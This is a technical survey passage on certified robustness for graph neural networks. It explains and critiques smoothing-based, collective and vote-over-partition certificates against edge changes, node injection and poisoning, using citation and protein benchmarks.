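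The likelihood ratio of a random graph then depends only on how many of the changed pairs the noise has flipped in each region. The greedy algorithm described earlier therefore processes $\prod_i(R_i+1)$ groups of random graphs. With one changed pair in one region and 45 in another, there are $2\cdot46=92$ groups.

The method was tested on artificial graphs of 20 nodes. Ten nodes form either a ring or a complete graph, which determines the class. The other ten form a random graph unrelated to the class, and a single edge joins the two halves. The base classifier is a support vector machine that compares graphs by how many nodes of each degree they have. With flip probabilities of 0.02 in the informative half and 0.45 in the random half, the certificates for all 100 test graphs covered one flip in the informative half and 45 in the random half. With a probability of 0.02 everywhere, the certificate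 covered one flip.

The number is large because the random half has high noise. At a flip probability of 0.45, the original edges are almost unrecognisable, and a vote share of about 0.91 is enough to certify all 45 flips in that half alone. At 0.02, certifying a single flip requires a vote share of 0.99.

The comparison of 46 flips with one overstates the method's advantage. Of the 46 flips, 45 are all the node pairs in the random half, and anyone who knows that this half is irrelevant can delete it before classifying the graph, which makes the classifier immune to any change there without smoothing. The new certificate also does not cover the 100 node pairs that join the two halves, because the noise never changes them, whereas the ordinary certificate's single flip can be at any of the 190 pairs. The method is more useful for a region that matters somewhat, where deleting it would reduce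 accuracy and low noise would give a small radius.

On the MUTAG molecules, Osselin and colleagues treated the existing edges as one region and the absent ones as the other, which allows a comparison with sparse smoothing. The new method certified at least as many graphs wherever both methods certified any. At five combinations of additions and deletions, only the new method certified any graphs, and at two, only sparse smoothing did. The test set is a tenth of MUTAG, about 19 graphs, so one graph changes the result by about 5 percentage points. Osselin and colleagues report a deletion probability of 0.04 but say they follow the setup of Bojchevski and colleagues, who used 0.4. If 0.04 is not a misprint, they tested sparse smoothing with far less noise than in its original experiment.

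The proof requires the regions to be the same for the original and the attacked graph. In the artificial graphs, the regions follow from which half each node belongs to. In the MUTAG test they follow from the original edges, so the certified classifier needs those edges even when it receives an altered molecule. Anyone who had them could restore the molecule. Sparse smoothing avoids the problem because its noise depends on the edges of the graph it receives, and its proof accounts for how the noise differs between the two graphs.

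Osselin and colleagues leave the automatic choice of regions to future work but suggest, among other ideas, looking for edges between nodes with dissimilar features. Regions chosen from features alone would satisfy the proof's requirement, as long as the attacker can change only edges.

### Injected nodes

In a citation graph, an attacker who cannot alter other people's papers can still publish new ones. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) certifies predictions for single nodes against this kind of node injection. The attacker may inject up to $\rho$ nodes with any features, each with at most $\tau$ edges. The edge limit reflects the attacker's wish to avoid detection, and many known attacks keep injected nodes at or below the average degree.

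One can apply sparse smoothing here by placing $\rho$ isolated nodes in the clean graph beforehand and certifying $\rho\tau$ added edges. Under noise that only deletes edges, all the injected edges disappear together with probability $p_e^{\rho\tau}$, which shrinks quickly. Lai, Zhu and colleagues therefore also delete whole nodes, with all their edges, with probability $p_n$. An injected node does no harm if the noise deletes it. Otherwise, each of its edges has to disappear, either directly or because the noise deletes the node at the other end. All injected nodes are cut off with probability

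$$\tilde p=\Big(p_n+(1-p_n)\,(p_e+p_n-p_e p_n)^{\tau}\Big)^{\rho}.$$

If they are cut off, the GNN votes as it would on the clean graph, and in all other cases the proof gives the vote to the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe if

$$\tilde p\,p_y>\tilde p\,p_c+(1-\tilde p).$$

This requires $\tilde p>0.5$ regardless of the GNN. The proof assumes only that isolated nodes do not affect the predictions for other nodes, which is true of message-passing GNNs.

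With ten injected nodes of five edges each and both deletion probabilities at 0.9, $\tilde p$ is 0.95, compared with 0.005 for edge deletion alone. But node deletion also removes real citations, since an edge survives only if both its endpoints do. A fairer comparison fixes $\tilde p$ at the minimum of 0.5 and compares how many real edges can survive on average.

| Injected nodes | Edges per injected node | Real edges left, deleting edges only | Real edges left, deleting nodes only |
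|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 5 | 12.9% | 26.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 3.4% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Mixtures of the two kinds of noise lie in between. By this measure, deleting nodes helps most against a single injected node with many edges. Against ten injected nodes, either kind of noise leaves the average Cora-ML paper with at most 0.1 neighbours, so the smoothed GNN relies almost entirely on the paper's own abstract.

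The method also works against poisoning. It treats training and prediction as one function and trains a new GCN on each of 1,000 random graphs. Many papers are isolated in these graphs, and a GCN trained without isolated nodes may classify them badly. One variant of the method therefore ignores the prediction for a paper in any random graph where that paper is isolated.

Discarding votes, as the confidence filter in *AuditVotes* does, can invalidate a certificate because the attack may change how often votes are discarded. Here the theorem bounds this change by assuming that the attacker at most doubles the degree of any node. This gives weakly connected papers only limited protection. The attacker may add just one edge to a paper with one citation, whereas Nettack was allowed three changes for such a paper.

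With up to ten injected nodes of five edges each, Lai and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 35% for the basic method and 55% for the variant. Sparse smoothing and a second adapted method, which ignores edges and treats each node as an independent data point, both had 0%. Sparse smoothing cannot do better than 0% here unless the noise deletes more than 98.6% of the edges. Both 35% and 55% are well below the 70% or more that the MLPs of Gosch, Chen and colleagues reached on Cora-ML and CiteSeer, the two citation graphs in these experiments. An injected node without a label cannot affect an MLP, in training or afterwards.

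## Collective certificates for many nodes at once

A single-node certificate must hold even for the altered graph that is worst for that node. To estimate how many of Cora-ML's 2,810 predictions an attack could change, researchers usually count the nodes that have such a certificate, as the certified ratios in earlier sections do. This count is valid but pessimistic, because a real attacker produces only one altered graph and the model classifies every node on it.

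### One altered graph for all nodes

Suppose three papers in a citation graph have receptive fields that share no edges. Changing a paper's predicted class takes two edge changes in its receptive field, and the attacker can make two changes in total. The attacker could change any one of the predictions, so single-node certificates guarantee none of them. But changing two predictions would take four edge changes, so at least two of the three always stay the same.

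For a set $T$ of target nodes, the two ways of counting are

$$\sum_{n\in T}\ \min_{G'\in\mathcal{B}(G)} \mathbf{1}\big[f_n(G')=f_n(G)\big]\ \le\ \min_{G'\in\mathcal{B}(G)}\ \sum_{n\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[f_n(G')=f_n(G)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. On the left the attacker picks a new graph for each node, and on the right it picks one graph for all of them. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, first presented in 2021, gave the first certificate for the right-hand side.

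A collective certificate guarantees how many predictions will stay the same, but not which ones. In the example, two papers keep their predictions, but the attacker decides which two, so the owner of the graph cannot rely on any particular one. Collective certificates are therefore suited to evaluating the model as a whole. For instance, if $T$ consists of the correctly classified nodes, dividing the guaranteed number by the total number of nodes gives a certified accuracy.

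Evaluating all nodes on the same perturbed graph does not help if the certificates ignore where the changes are. An ordinary smoothing certificate covers any $r$ changes anywhere in the graph, so an attacker with a budget of ten can make ten changes in one corner and produce a graph outside the certificate of every node with a radius below ten. Both sides of the inequality then give the same count. The collective certificate improves on this count by using the nodes' receptive fields.

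### Sharing out the budget

Suppose the attacker can only delete edges. Let $p_n$ be the smallest number of deletions for which the single-node certificate of node $n$ fails, and let $R_n$ be the set of edges in its receptive field. Restoring all deleted edges outside $R_n$ does not change the prediction for $n$, because those edges cannot influence it. If fewer than $p_n$ edges are still missing, the certificate covers the restored graph, so the prediction on the altered graph also equals the original one. The attacker must therefore delete at least $p_n$ edges inside $R_n$ to change the prediction for $n$.

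The attacker's best plan is then the solution of an integer program. The variable $b_e$ is 1 if the attacker deletes edge $e$, and $t_n$ is 1 if node $n$ loses its certificate:

$$\max_{b,t}\ \sum_{n\in T} t_n \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{e\in R_n} b_e \ge p_n\,t_n \ \text{ for all } n,\qquad \sum_e b_e\le r,\qquad b_e,t_n\in\{0,1\}.$$

The number of guaranteed predictions is $|T|$ minus this maximum. For the three papers, $p_n=2$ and $r=2$, so the maximum is 1 and the number of guaranteed predictions is $3-1=2$.

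If every edge lies in at most $k$ receptive fields and changing any node's prediction takes at least $p$ deletions, then $r$ deletions can change at most $kr/p$ predictions. With $k=50$, $p=5$ and $r=100$, at most 1,000 predictions can change, so at least 1,810 of the 2,810 predictions on Cora-ML would stay the same under a budget far larger than any single-node radius.

When an attacker can make several kinds of change, one number per node cannot describe its certificate. Schuchardt and colleagues allow separate budgets for added words, deleted words, added edges and deleted edges, and describe each node by the smallest combinations that its certificate does not cover. A node might be certified against five deleted words alone, two deleted words and one deleted edge, or two deleted edges alone. Written as (deleted edges, deleted words), its smallest uncovered combinations are $(0,6)$, $(1,3)$,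 $(2,1)$ and $(3,0)$. The program counts the node as lost if the changes in its receptive field equal or exceed one of these combinations in every component. The method finds the combinations once per node, by starting at zero changes and increasing the budgets until the certificate fails, and reuses them for every attack strength.

The program can also limit the changes at each node, or the number of nodes the attacker controls, even if the single-node certificates don't account for such limits. For example, it can model an attacker who controls a few accounts in a social network and can change only edges that touch those accounts.

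Solving the integer program exactly becomes impractical as the budget grows. For one smoothed GCN on Cora, the time rose from 0.24 seconds to 64 hours as the budget for edge deletions increased, and the researchers had to stop at 8 changes for one kind of attack and 12 for the other. They therefore let all variables take fractional values, which gives a linear program. Like the relaxations for single nodes, this can weaken the guarantee but not invalidate it. For the three papers and a budget of three, the relaxed attacker breaks 1.5 papers, so the bound is 1.5 surviving predictions, which rounds up to the exact answer of 2. In cases small enough to solve exactly for comparison, the relaxation lowered the certified ratio by at most 4% for word deletions and 4.3% for edge deletions.

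A careless relaxation can add up partial damage across nodes whose receptive fields overlap. If 100 nodes depend on the same edges and each needs ten deletions to break, nine deletions break none of them, but the relaxation would count every node as 90% lost. The general program of Schuchardt and colleagues avoids this, because a node whose certificate covers the entire budget has no uncovered combination, so its $t_n$ must be 0. Their linear program therefore guarantees at least as many robust nodes as the single-node certificates do.

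### What tightness means here

Schuchardt and colleagues prove that the integer program is tight if its single-node certificates come from the smoothing method with separate flip probabilities. This means that no certificate based only on the vote shares and the receptive fields can guarantee more nodes.

The proof builds an altered graph from the attacker's best plan and constructs a model that reaches the bound on it. For each node that keeps its certificate, this model behaves like the real base classifier. For each node that loses it, the model uses the worst classifier from the single-node proof, restricted to the changes inside that node's receptive field. This classifier has the same vote share as the real one on the original graph, but on the altered graph another class wins at least half the votes. The smoothed version of the constructed model therefore keeps exactly as many predictions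 as the program guarantees.

The constructed model can use an unrelated rule for each node, whereas a GCN applies the same weights everywhere. A proof that used the shared weights might give a stronger guarantee. The theorem also covers only the integer program, while all the main experiments use the relaxation.

### Results for word changes and edge deletions

The largest gains are for changes to node features. The researchers trained two-layer GNNs on 20 nodes per class and repeated each test five times. For smoothing, they divided the allowed error of 1% by the number of nodes so that all the single-node certificates hold at the same time.

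They summarise a certificate by an average radius, in which each budget counts in proportion to the certified ratio $\omega(r)$ at that budget:

$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_r r\,\omega(r)}{\sum_r \omega(r)}.$$

These figures are not comparable with the average radii per node in earlier sections, because $\bar r$ would be 5 if every node were certified for up to ten changes and no more. The table gives the results for GCNs.

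| Graph | Attacker's changes | Single-node certificate | $\bar r$, nodes counted separately | $\bar r$, collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Deleted words | Smoothing | 7.18 | 351.73 |
| Reuters | Deleted words | Smoothing | 6.54 | 265.62 |
| WebKB | Deleted words | Smoothing | 8.08 | 309.32 |
| CiteSeer | Added words | Convex relaxation | 17.12 | 971.36 |

The rise from 7 to 351 on CiteSeer, which the paper's abstract highlights, is for deleted words, not edges. CiteSeer has 2,110 papers, so 351 deletions are one word for every six abstracts. An attacker who makes all 351 deletions near one paper can still change that paper's class. The row for added words uses the relaxation of Zügner and Günnemann on an ordinary GCN, with at most 21 added words per abstract.

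Collective certificates also change which graph looks most robust. Certified ratios were highest on Cora-ML when nodes were counted separately, but highest on PubMed under the collective certificate. The researchers attribute this to differences in the graphs' structure. Solving the linear program took 0.29 seconds on CiteSeer, 2 seconds on Cora-ML and 336 seconds on PubMed. Better single-node certificates led to better collective ones. A GNN that combines neighbours using the soft medoid, which is more robust than the average, kept a collective certified ratio of 88.3% at 21 deleted words, compared with 76.9% for the GCN.

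The edge experiments cover only deletions, with noise that deletes each edge with probability 0.4 and adds none. Given the number of samples and the divided error rate, even a unanimous vote certifies a single node against at most 11 deletions on Cora-ML, so counting nodes separately guarantees nothing at 12. The collective certificate still guaranteed some predictions at 1,000 deletions, an eighth of all citations, and limiting the attacker to one deletion per node more than doubled the share of predictions guaranteed.

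In another test, the attacker could delete up to 16 edges at each node it controlled, a limit higher than the degree of about 95% of the nodes. For any fixed number of controlled nodes, the certified ratio stopped falling once the global budget was large enough. For example, an attacker controlling ten nodes can delete at most 160 edges, so raising the global budget beyond 160 has no effect. When the attacker could delete both words and edges, the collective certificate guaranteed half the predictions against up to 39 deleted words, compared with at most 6 when each node was certified separately.

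If a graph may already contain up to $r$ forged citations, a collective certificate for $r$ deletions gives the number of predictions that must be the same as on the clean graph.

### Why inserted edges remove the gain

The argument requires receptive fields that the attacker cannot enlarge, but inserting edges enlarges them. Schuchardt and colleagues define the receptive field as everything that can influence a prediction on some allowed graph. If the attacker can insert edges freely, the receptive field of even a two-layer GNN is therefore the whole graph. Every change then counts against every node, and the collective certificate is no better than counting the nodes certified separately.

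This is much more cautious than the attack requires. Adding one edge between two papers with six neighbours each directly affects about 14 predictions of a two-layer GCN, those of the two papers and their neighbours. It also slightly changes message weights further out. A method that fixes the receptive fields in advance cannot use this limited reach, because it must allow for every edge the attacker might add. Smoothing noise that inserts edges causes the same problem, because any distant edge may then affect a prediction in some random graph. The noise in the edge experiments therefore only deletes edges.

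Schuchardt and colleagues call edge insertion inherently harder and less relevant in practice. The second claim is doubtful for an analyst who wants protection against future attacks, because inserting edges is usually easier than deleting them.

The gain also shrinks under deletions alone if receptive fields are large. In the three-paper example, if all three papers depended on the same two edges, deleting both would change all three predictions. A six-layer GCN's receptive fields cover most or all of CiteSeer, and APPNP spreads predictions over the whole graph. To apply the certificate to APPNP, the researchers kept only the 64 largest weights for each node and set the rest to zero.

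### Different noise for each part of the graph

A model's prediction for a node may draw on the whole graph but depend mostly on nearby nodes. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) use this in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* by smoothing each output with its own noise. To classify a paper in a citation graph, they add little noise to abstracts in the paper's own part of the graph and more to distant ones.

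Each resulting certificate assigns a weight to every possible change. The prediction for node $n$ is safe if

$$\sum_d w^{(n)}_d\, b_d<\eta^{(n)},$$

where $b_d$ is 1 if the attacker changes entry $d$, and $\eta^{(n)}$ measures how clear the prediction is. These inequalities replace the receptive-field constraints in the program. If the weights are equal inside the receptive field and zero outside it, the program reduces to the earlier collective certificate.

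Suppose two nodes in different clusters both have $\eta=3$, and a change in a node's own cluster has weight 1. If changes in the other cluster also have weight 1, three changes break both nodes. With weight 0.5, the attacker needs four changes, two in each cluster. With weight 0, the attacker needs six.

The usual smoothing proof is impractical here, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of different noise levels. The replacement averages the model's confidence scores instead of counting votes. Let $\mu$ be the average score of the predicted class over the noisy inputs and $\zeta$ the variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an attack can lower $\mu$ by at most $\sqrt{\zeta(K-1)}$, where $K$ is a number that measures how much the attack changes the distribution of noisy inputs. The prediction is safe if $\mu$ stays above one half. Since the noise acts independently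 on each entry, $K$ is a product with one factor per change. Taking logarithms turns the product into the weighted sum above, with

$$\eta=\ln\left(1+\frac{(\mu-\tfrac12)^2}{\zeta}\right).$$

If the noise adds words with probability $p_+$ and deletes them with probability $p_-$, a deleted word has weight $\log\left(\frac{p_+^2}{1-p_-}+\frac{(1-p_+)^2}{p_-}\right)$ and an added word has weight $\log\left(\frac{(1-p_-)^2}{p_+}+\frac{p_-^2}{1-p_+}\right)$. The table gives both weights for $p_+=0.01$ and the largest radii for a prediction with $\mu=0.9$ and $\zeta=0.04$.

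| $p_-$ | Weight of a deleted word | Weight of an added word | Most deletions | Most additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 2.80 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 48 | 10 |

With a noise level of 0.6 in the paper's own cluster and 0.95 elsewhere, the attacker would have to delete 49 distant words to do as much damage as deleting four nearby ones. At both noise levels, adding a word weighs several times as much as deleting one.

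The graph experiments test only word changes, so they are indirect evidence about edges. The researchers divided CiteSeer into five clusters and set the noise between two clusters according to how many edges join them. For APPNP and deleted words, some locally smoothed models were over 7 points more accurate than any model with uniform noise and also had larger average radii. Part of this gain does not come from shared budgets, because the score-based certificate alone beat the older vote-based one for deletions. On Cora-ML, a 20% larger average radius came with a 2.8-point loss of accuracy. For added words, the method did worse than uniform noise in some tests, including those with a six-layer GCN, mainly because the score-based certificate is weak when $p_+$ is small.

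Localized smoothing also needs a separate set of random samples for each noise pattern. With five clusters, each prediction gets a fifth of a fixed total. On images divided into 15 cells, most of the method's advantage disappeared when the competing method used the same total number of samples.

### Injected nodes

In a citation graph, an attacker can insert edges by publishing new papers, but each new paper can reach only a limited number of targets. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses this limit to build a collective certificate. As in the earlier single-node certificate against injection, the attacker adds up to $\rho$ nodes with at most $\tau$ edges each, and the noise deletes edges with probability $p_e$ and whole nodes with probability $p_n$.

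Instead of fixing receptive fields, the program counts the routes from injected nodes to each target. A message crosses one edge with probability at most $s=(1-p_e)(1-p_n)$. If target $v$ has $a_v$ direct links from injected nodes and $b_v$ routes of two steps, and its winning class leads the runner-up by $c_v$ in vote share, the target loses its certificate when

$$a_v\ln(1-s)+b_v\ln(1-s^2)\ \le\ \ln\left(1-\frac{c_v}{2}\right).$$

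The condition is linear in the numbers of routes. However, a route through two injected nodes exists only if the attacker creates both of its edges, which introduces products of unknowns and makes the problem NP-hard. A standard relaxation adds a variable for each product, about $\rho^2|T|$ in total. Lai and colleagues first add up each injected node's links to other injected nodes, which leaves about $\rho|T|$ products. For 140 injected nodes and 100 targets, that is 14,000 extra variables instead of nearly 2 million. The smaller program was also tighter. On Cora-ML, with $p_e=0.7$ and $p_n=0.9$, it certified 56.4% of the targets against 140 injected nodes, compared with 17.8% for the standard relaxation.

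The next table compares it with single-node certificates for 100 randomly chosen test nodes that the model classified correctly. Injected nodes could have up to six edges on Cora-ML and four on CiteSeer. The third column gives the average number of real neighbours that a node still has if the noise has not deleted the node itself.

| Graph | $p_e$, $p_n$ | Neighbours left | Certified separately (%), 20 / 50 / 140 injected | Certified collectively (%), 20 / 50 / 140 injected |
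|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.17 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 92.6 / 83.6 / 56.4 |
| Cora-ML | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.06 | 100 / 100 / 0 | 97.8 / 94.8 / 86.2 |
| CiteSeer | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 89.4 / 75.6 / 36.0 |
| CiteSeer | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.07 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 97.0 / 93.0 / 81.2 |

In the last row, $s=0.02$, so a target with a unanimous vote loses its certificate only after about 35 direct links. The attacker has $140\cdot4=560$ links, enough to do this to 16 targets. Two-step routes and less than unanimous votes explain most of the rest of the 18.8% that the program counts as lost. The abstract describes 140 injected nodes as 5% of the graph, which is right for Cora-ML, but they are 6.6% of CiteSeer.

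With 20 injected nodes, the collective certificate is worse than certifying each node separately. Each target can have at most 20 direct links, so none loses its certificate, but the relaxation spreads 80 links over the targets and counts the partial damage as about three lost nodes. Lai and colleagues suggest running both certificates, which takes little extra computation because both use the same votes.

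The large budgets depend on noise that leaves most papers without neighbours, so the MLP is again the relevant baseline. Lai and colleagues excluded noise settings that made the GNN less accurate than an MLP, but injected nodes can lower only the GNN's accuracy. If the attacker targets 100 nodes and can break 18 of them, the GNN needs a large lead in accuracy to be the better choice. The comparison favours the GNN more when all the test nodes are targets, since the same 560 links can then change only a small share of more than 1,500 predictions. In that test, certified accuracy fell only slightly as the number of injected nodes grew, and the program took less than three minutes.

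The program covers only two-layer GNNs, since longer routes involve products of three or more unknowns. It also assumes the attack comes after training. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) gives collective certificates against labels flipped before training, but not against edge changes, and only for graphs up to about the size of Cora-ML or CiteSeer. The joint method that Gosch and colleagues published in 2026 covers an attacker who changes both labels and edges before training, but it certifies one test node at a time.

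## Certificates from voting over pieces of the graph

Randomized smoothing collects votes on randomly altered copies of the graph, so it has to estimate them. If each vote instead comes from a fixed piece of the graph, and no two pieces share an edge, the votes can be counted exactly and the certificate computed from the count. The same approach also gives certificates against an attacker who changes the graph before training, a case that few other certificates for edge changes cover.

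### One changed edge, one changed vote

The method assigns every edge to one of $k$ pieces. It feeds the names of the edge's two endpoints into a hash function, which always returns the same random-looking number for the same text. The remainder after dividing that number by $k$ determines the edge's piece. Each piece keeps all nodes and their features but only its own edges. A GNN classifies the target on every piece, and the method predicts the class with the most votes.

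Since an edge's piece depends only on its endpoints, adding or deleting an edge alters one piece and leaves every other edge where it was. Each change therefore affects at most one vote. The worst case is a vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If $n_c$ pieces vote for class $c$ and $y$ is the winner, the certified radius is

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_y-\max_{c\neq y}\left(n_c+\mathbf{1}[c<y]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

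where the classes have numbers and a tie goes to the lower one. Suppose 70 of 100 pieces vote for one class, 25 for another and 5 for the rest. The lead is 45 votes and the radius is 22 edges. After 22 changes the winner still leads by at least 48 votes to 47, but a 23rd change could reverse the result. The certificate covers any mixture of 22 additions and deletions, anywhere in the graph.

*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first such classifier for graphs and proves that the radius cannot be improved without information about the base classifier. However, its printed formula handles ties differently and can be one too high. In the example, it gives 23 if the winning class has the lower class number, although that class would then lose by 47 votes to 48. Later papers use the version above.

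### Exact counts and sparse pieces

The proof involves no probabilities, so the certificate has no confidence limit or error rate. Certifying a node takes 100 runs of the GNN instead of a million, and the certificate counts exactly the votes that the deployed classifier casts. It also treats added and deleted edges alike. A lead of three votes is always enough to certify a prediction against one added or deleted edge, whereas smoothing with $p_+=0.01$ and $p_-=0.6$ needs a vote share above 0.825 for one added edge.

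The drawback is that each vote comes from a very sparse graph. With 100 pieces, a piece of Cora-ML has about 80 citations among 2,810 papers. The radius can't exceed half the number of pieces, so a larger radius requires even sparser ones. Smoothing can certify a larger radius at the same sparsity. Noise that deletes each edge with probability 0.99 also leaves about 1% of the edges, and a unanimous vote under this noise certifies up to 68 additions, compared with at most 50 changes for 100 pieces. Voting over fixed pieces is faster, though, and its certificates hold with certainty.

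Xia and colleagues hash the nodes' identification numbers, so renumbering the nodes moves edges to different pieces. The classifier is therefore not equivariant, and its certificate does not extend to renumbered graphs. This is a problem for comparing computer programs, for example, because an attacker can rewrite the code to change the node numbers in its graph without changing what the program does.

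### Changes made after training

GNNCert classifies whole graphs and assumes that the attacker acts after training. To cover rewritten node features, Xia and colleagues use a second kind of piece, which keeps every edge but includes the features of only some nodes. Rewriting one node's features then changes at most one vote. To cover changes to both edges and features, they use one piece for every combination of an edge group and a feature group. With ten groups of each there are 100 pieces, but each edge appears in ten of them, so a prediction that can survive 22 changed votes is protected against only two changed edges.

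*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) extended the method to node classification and to attackers who also inject or delete nodes. In a GNN, a node without edges cannot influence any other node, so an injected node with five edges can affect at most five pieces and change at most five votes. A second version splits each edge into two messages, one in each direction, and assigns each message to a piece according to its sender. All the messages a node sends are then in one piece, so injecting a node changes at most one vote, however many edges it has. The smoothing certificates against injected nodes, by contrast, had to limit the number of edges per injected node.

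In this version, a new edge between papers $u$ and $v$ alters the piece that carries $u$'s messages and the piece that carries $v$'s. In the first, $v$ receives a new message but passes nothing on, so only the vote on $v$ can change. In the second, the roles are reversed. If the hash put both papers' messages in the same piece, the edge alters only that piece. Either way, at most one vote changes for any one target. Rewriting the target's own abstract can change all the votes, because every piece includes it.

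Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% at 200 changes for node classification and about 60% at 10 changes for graph classification. For edge changes in graph classification, their first version creates the same pieces and votes as GNNCert, so the two have the same certified accuracy if they use the same GNN. The paper gives a default of 30 pieces for node classification, but a certificate for 200 changes needs at least 400 votes, so the 70% must come from at least 400 pieces. With 400 pieces, each piece of Cora-ML has about 21 citations.

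When the attacker can change both edges and features, the new method is clearly better than GNNCert. On the PROTEINS dataset, it certified up to 15 changes, compared with 7. It is also much faster than smoothing. Certification on Cora-ML took 7 seconds, compared with 1,658 for the smoothing method against injected nodes. On a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, using 80 pieces increased testing time from 1.1 seconds to 107 and reduced accuracy from 72% to 68%.

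Accuracy may also fall only slightly because the GNN made little use of the edges. In one test, a GNN classified program functions as vulnerable or not, with statements as nodes and the flow of control and data as edges. An average function has 117 edges, so dividing them among 30 pieces leaves about four in each, yet accuracy fell only from 70% to 69%. Always answering "vulnerable" would be right for about 60% of the functions. The GNN probably relied mainly on the statements themselves, which an attacker who changes only edges cannot alter.

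### Changes made before training

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, apply the method to poisoning. Their defense, PGNNCert, trains a separate GNN on each piece, and each GNN votes on its own piece. If training is deterministic, a changed edge affects the weights and vote of only one GNN. The certificate guarantees that the classifier trained on the attacked graph gives the target the same class as the one trained on the clean graph. Unlike an evasion certificate, this guarantee still holds when the model is retrained. The attacker may change edges, nodes and features but not labels.

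Li and colleagues use 50 pieces by default for node classification and 60 for graph classification. They report that the method tolerates up to 25 and 30 changes, respectively. This is half the number of pieces, and so the most that any model could reach. On Cora-ML with 60 pieces, the sender-based version had a certified accuracy of 58.8% for attacks of size 25. Its accuracy without an attack was 67.5%, and Metattack, a poisoning attack that targets the whole graph, lowered this only to 66.1% with 40 changes.

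The size of 25 covers only 12 edges here. During training, a new edge between $u$ and $v$ can alter two GNNs, because either paper may be a training example whose error affects the weights. Li and colleagues' theorem therefore counts each changed edge twice for node classification in the sender-based version, although they write of 25 edges and nodes in their summary of the results.

For graph classification, each edge counts once. The table gives certified accuracy in percent against edge changes in the training graphs. Both datasets contain proteins from two classes. Bagging is an older defense that trains each classifier on a random sample of the training set.

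| Dataset | Method | 0 edges | 5 edges | 10 edges | 15 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | Bagging | 75.6 | 20.5 | 0 | 0 |
| PROTEINS | PGNNCert, pieces by edge | 74.4 | 51.8 | 26.0 | 0 |
| PROTEINS | PGNNCert, pieces by sender | 77.8 | 47.4 | 10.2 | 0 |
| DD | Bagging | 78.5 | 31.1 | 0 | 0 |
| DD | PGNNCert, pieces by edge | 79.2 | 57.8 | 33.0 | 6.3 |
| DD | PGNNCert, pieces by sender | 77.1 | 34.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

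PGNNCert is far better than bagging, but its guarantees are still weak. PROTEINS has two classes, so a classifier that always predicts the more common one is right for at least half the proteins, however an attacker changes the edges. When the attacker can change ten edges, every certified accuracy in the table is below one half. An average PROTEINS graph has 73 edges, so each of the 60 pieces contains about one edge.

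Li and colleagues also tested injected nodes with five edges each. The sender-based version certified more nodes than any smoothing method in the comparison. The edge-based version did worse than the smoothing variant that ignores votes from random graphs in which the target node is isolated.

### Pieces with almost no edges

Gosch and colleagues argue that this kind of voting works poorly on citation graphs because each piece has too few edges. The method comes from image classification, where the pieces are subsets of the training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of 1,000 pieces would still contain 50, and the method reached a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flipped labels. Cora-ML has only 7,981 edges. If they are split into 50 pieces, each piece has about 160 edges, and a paper has 0.11 neighbours on average. With more than 50 pieces, Gosch and colleagues find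 virtually no connections left, and a GCN without edges is just an MLP. In their tests on Cora-ML, plain voting was less accurate than the MLP once there were more than about 30 pieces. A vote over 30 pieces can certify a radius of at most 15 edges, and only if it is unanimous.

They then ran the published PGNNCert code on its original data splits, using the sender-based version with 60 pieces because the code ran out of memory with more. Its certified accuracy was below that of the MLP on every dataset they tested, so they call PGNNCert's guarantee for node classification vacuous.

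The table compares the accuracies, in percent, that each group published for its models without an attack. For the two voting methods, the first figure is for dividing the graph by edge and the second for dividing it by sender. All the models were trained on 30% of the nodes, but on different splits.

| Dataset | MLP (Gosch and colleagues) | GCN (Li and colleagues) | AGNNCert | PGNNCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
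| Cora-ML | 74.0 | 73 | 70 / 68 | 68 / 68 |
| CiteSeer | 70.4 | 66 | 65 / 67 | 67 / 67 |
| PubMed | 73.1 | 86 | 81 / 82 | 83 / 85 |

Both voting methods are less accurate than the MLP on Cora-ML and CiteSeer, even without an attack. On PubMed, PGNNCert's published accuracy is about 10 to 12 points above the MLP's 73.1%, so its certificate could be useful there. However, that MLP has only eight hidden units, and a larger one might do much better. The conclusion for PubMed therefore depends on the rerun, in which both models used the same split.

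The criticism also applies to AGNNCert. Its certified accuracy of about 70% at 200 changes would be below the MLP's accuracy on Cora-ML and about equal to it on CiteSeer.

### Filling the pieces with predicted edges

Gosch and colleagues' remedy is self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. For an attacker who changes only edges before training, it works as follows:

1. Hash the edges into $k$ pieces, using the features of the two endpoints instead of their numbers.
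2. On each piece, train a GNN with all the features and all the training labels, and record how confident it is in each node's class.
3. Add edges between nodes that probably belong to the same class, starting with the pairs that have the highest total confidence.
4. Train a second GNN on the enlarged piece and let it vote.

The same proof applies because everything computed within a piece depends only on that piece's edges and on features and labels that the attacker cannot alter, so one changed edge still affects only one vote. Any GNN can serve as the voter. The pieces no longer have to supply all the edges themselves, so there can be up to 800 of them, which allows certificates for up to 400 edge changes, or 5% of Cora-ML's citations.

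If the attacker can also flip training labels, the hash divides the labels among the pieces too. With 80 pieces, each has only about ten of Cora-ML's 843 labels. The method adds predicted labels by first spreading the known labels along the edges and then having a GNN label the nodes it is most confident about, 50 per class by default. Exact certificates also exist for flipped labels alone, but the combined attack remains difficult to certify against. On the smaller graphs, Gosch and colleagues could use only about ten pieces. Self-training raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, but hardly any certified accuracy remained against even one changed label or edge.

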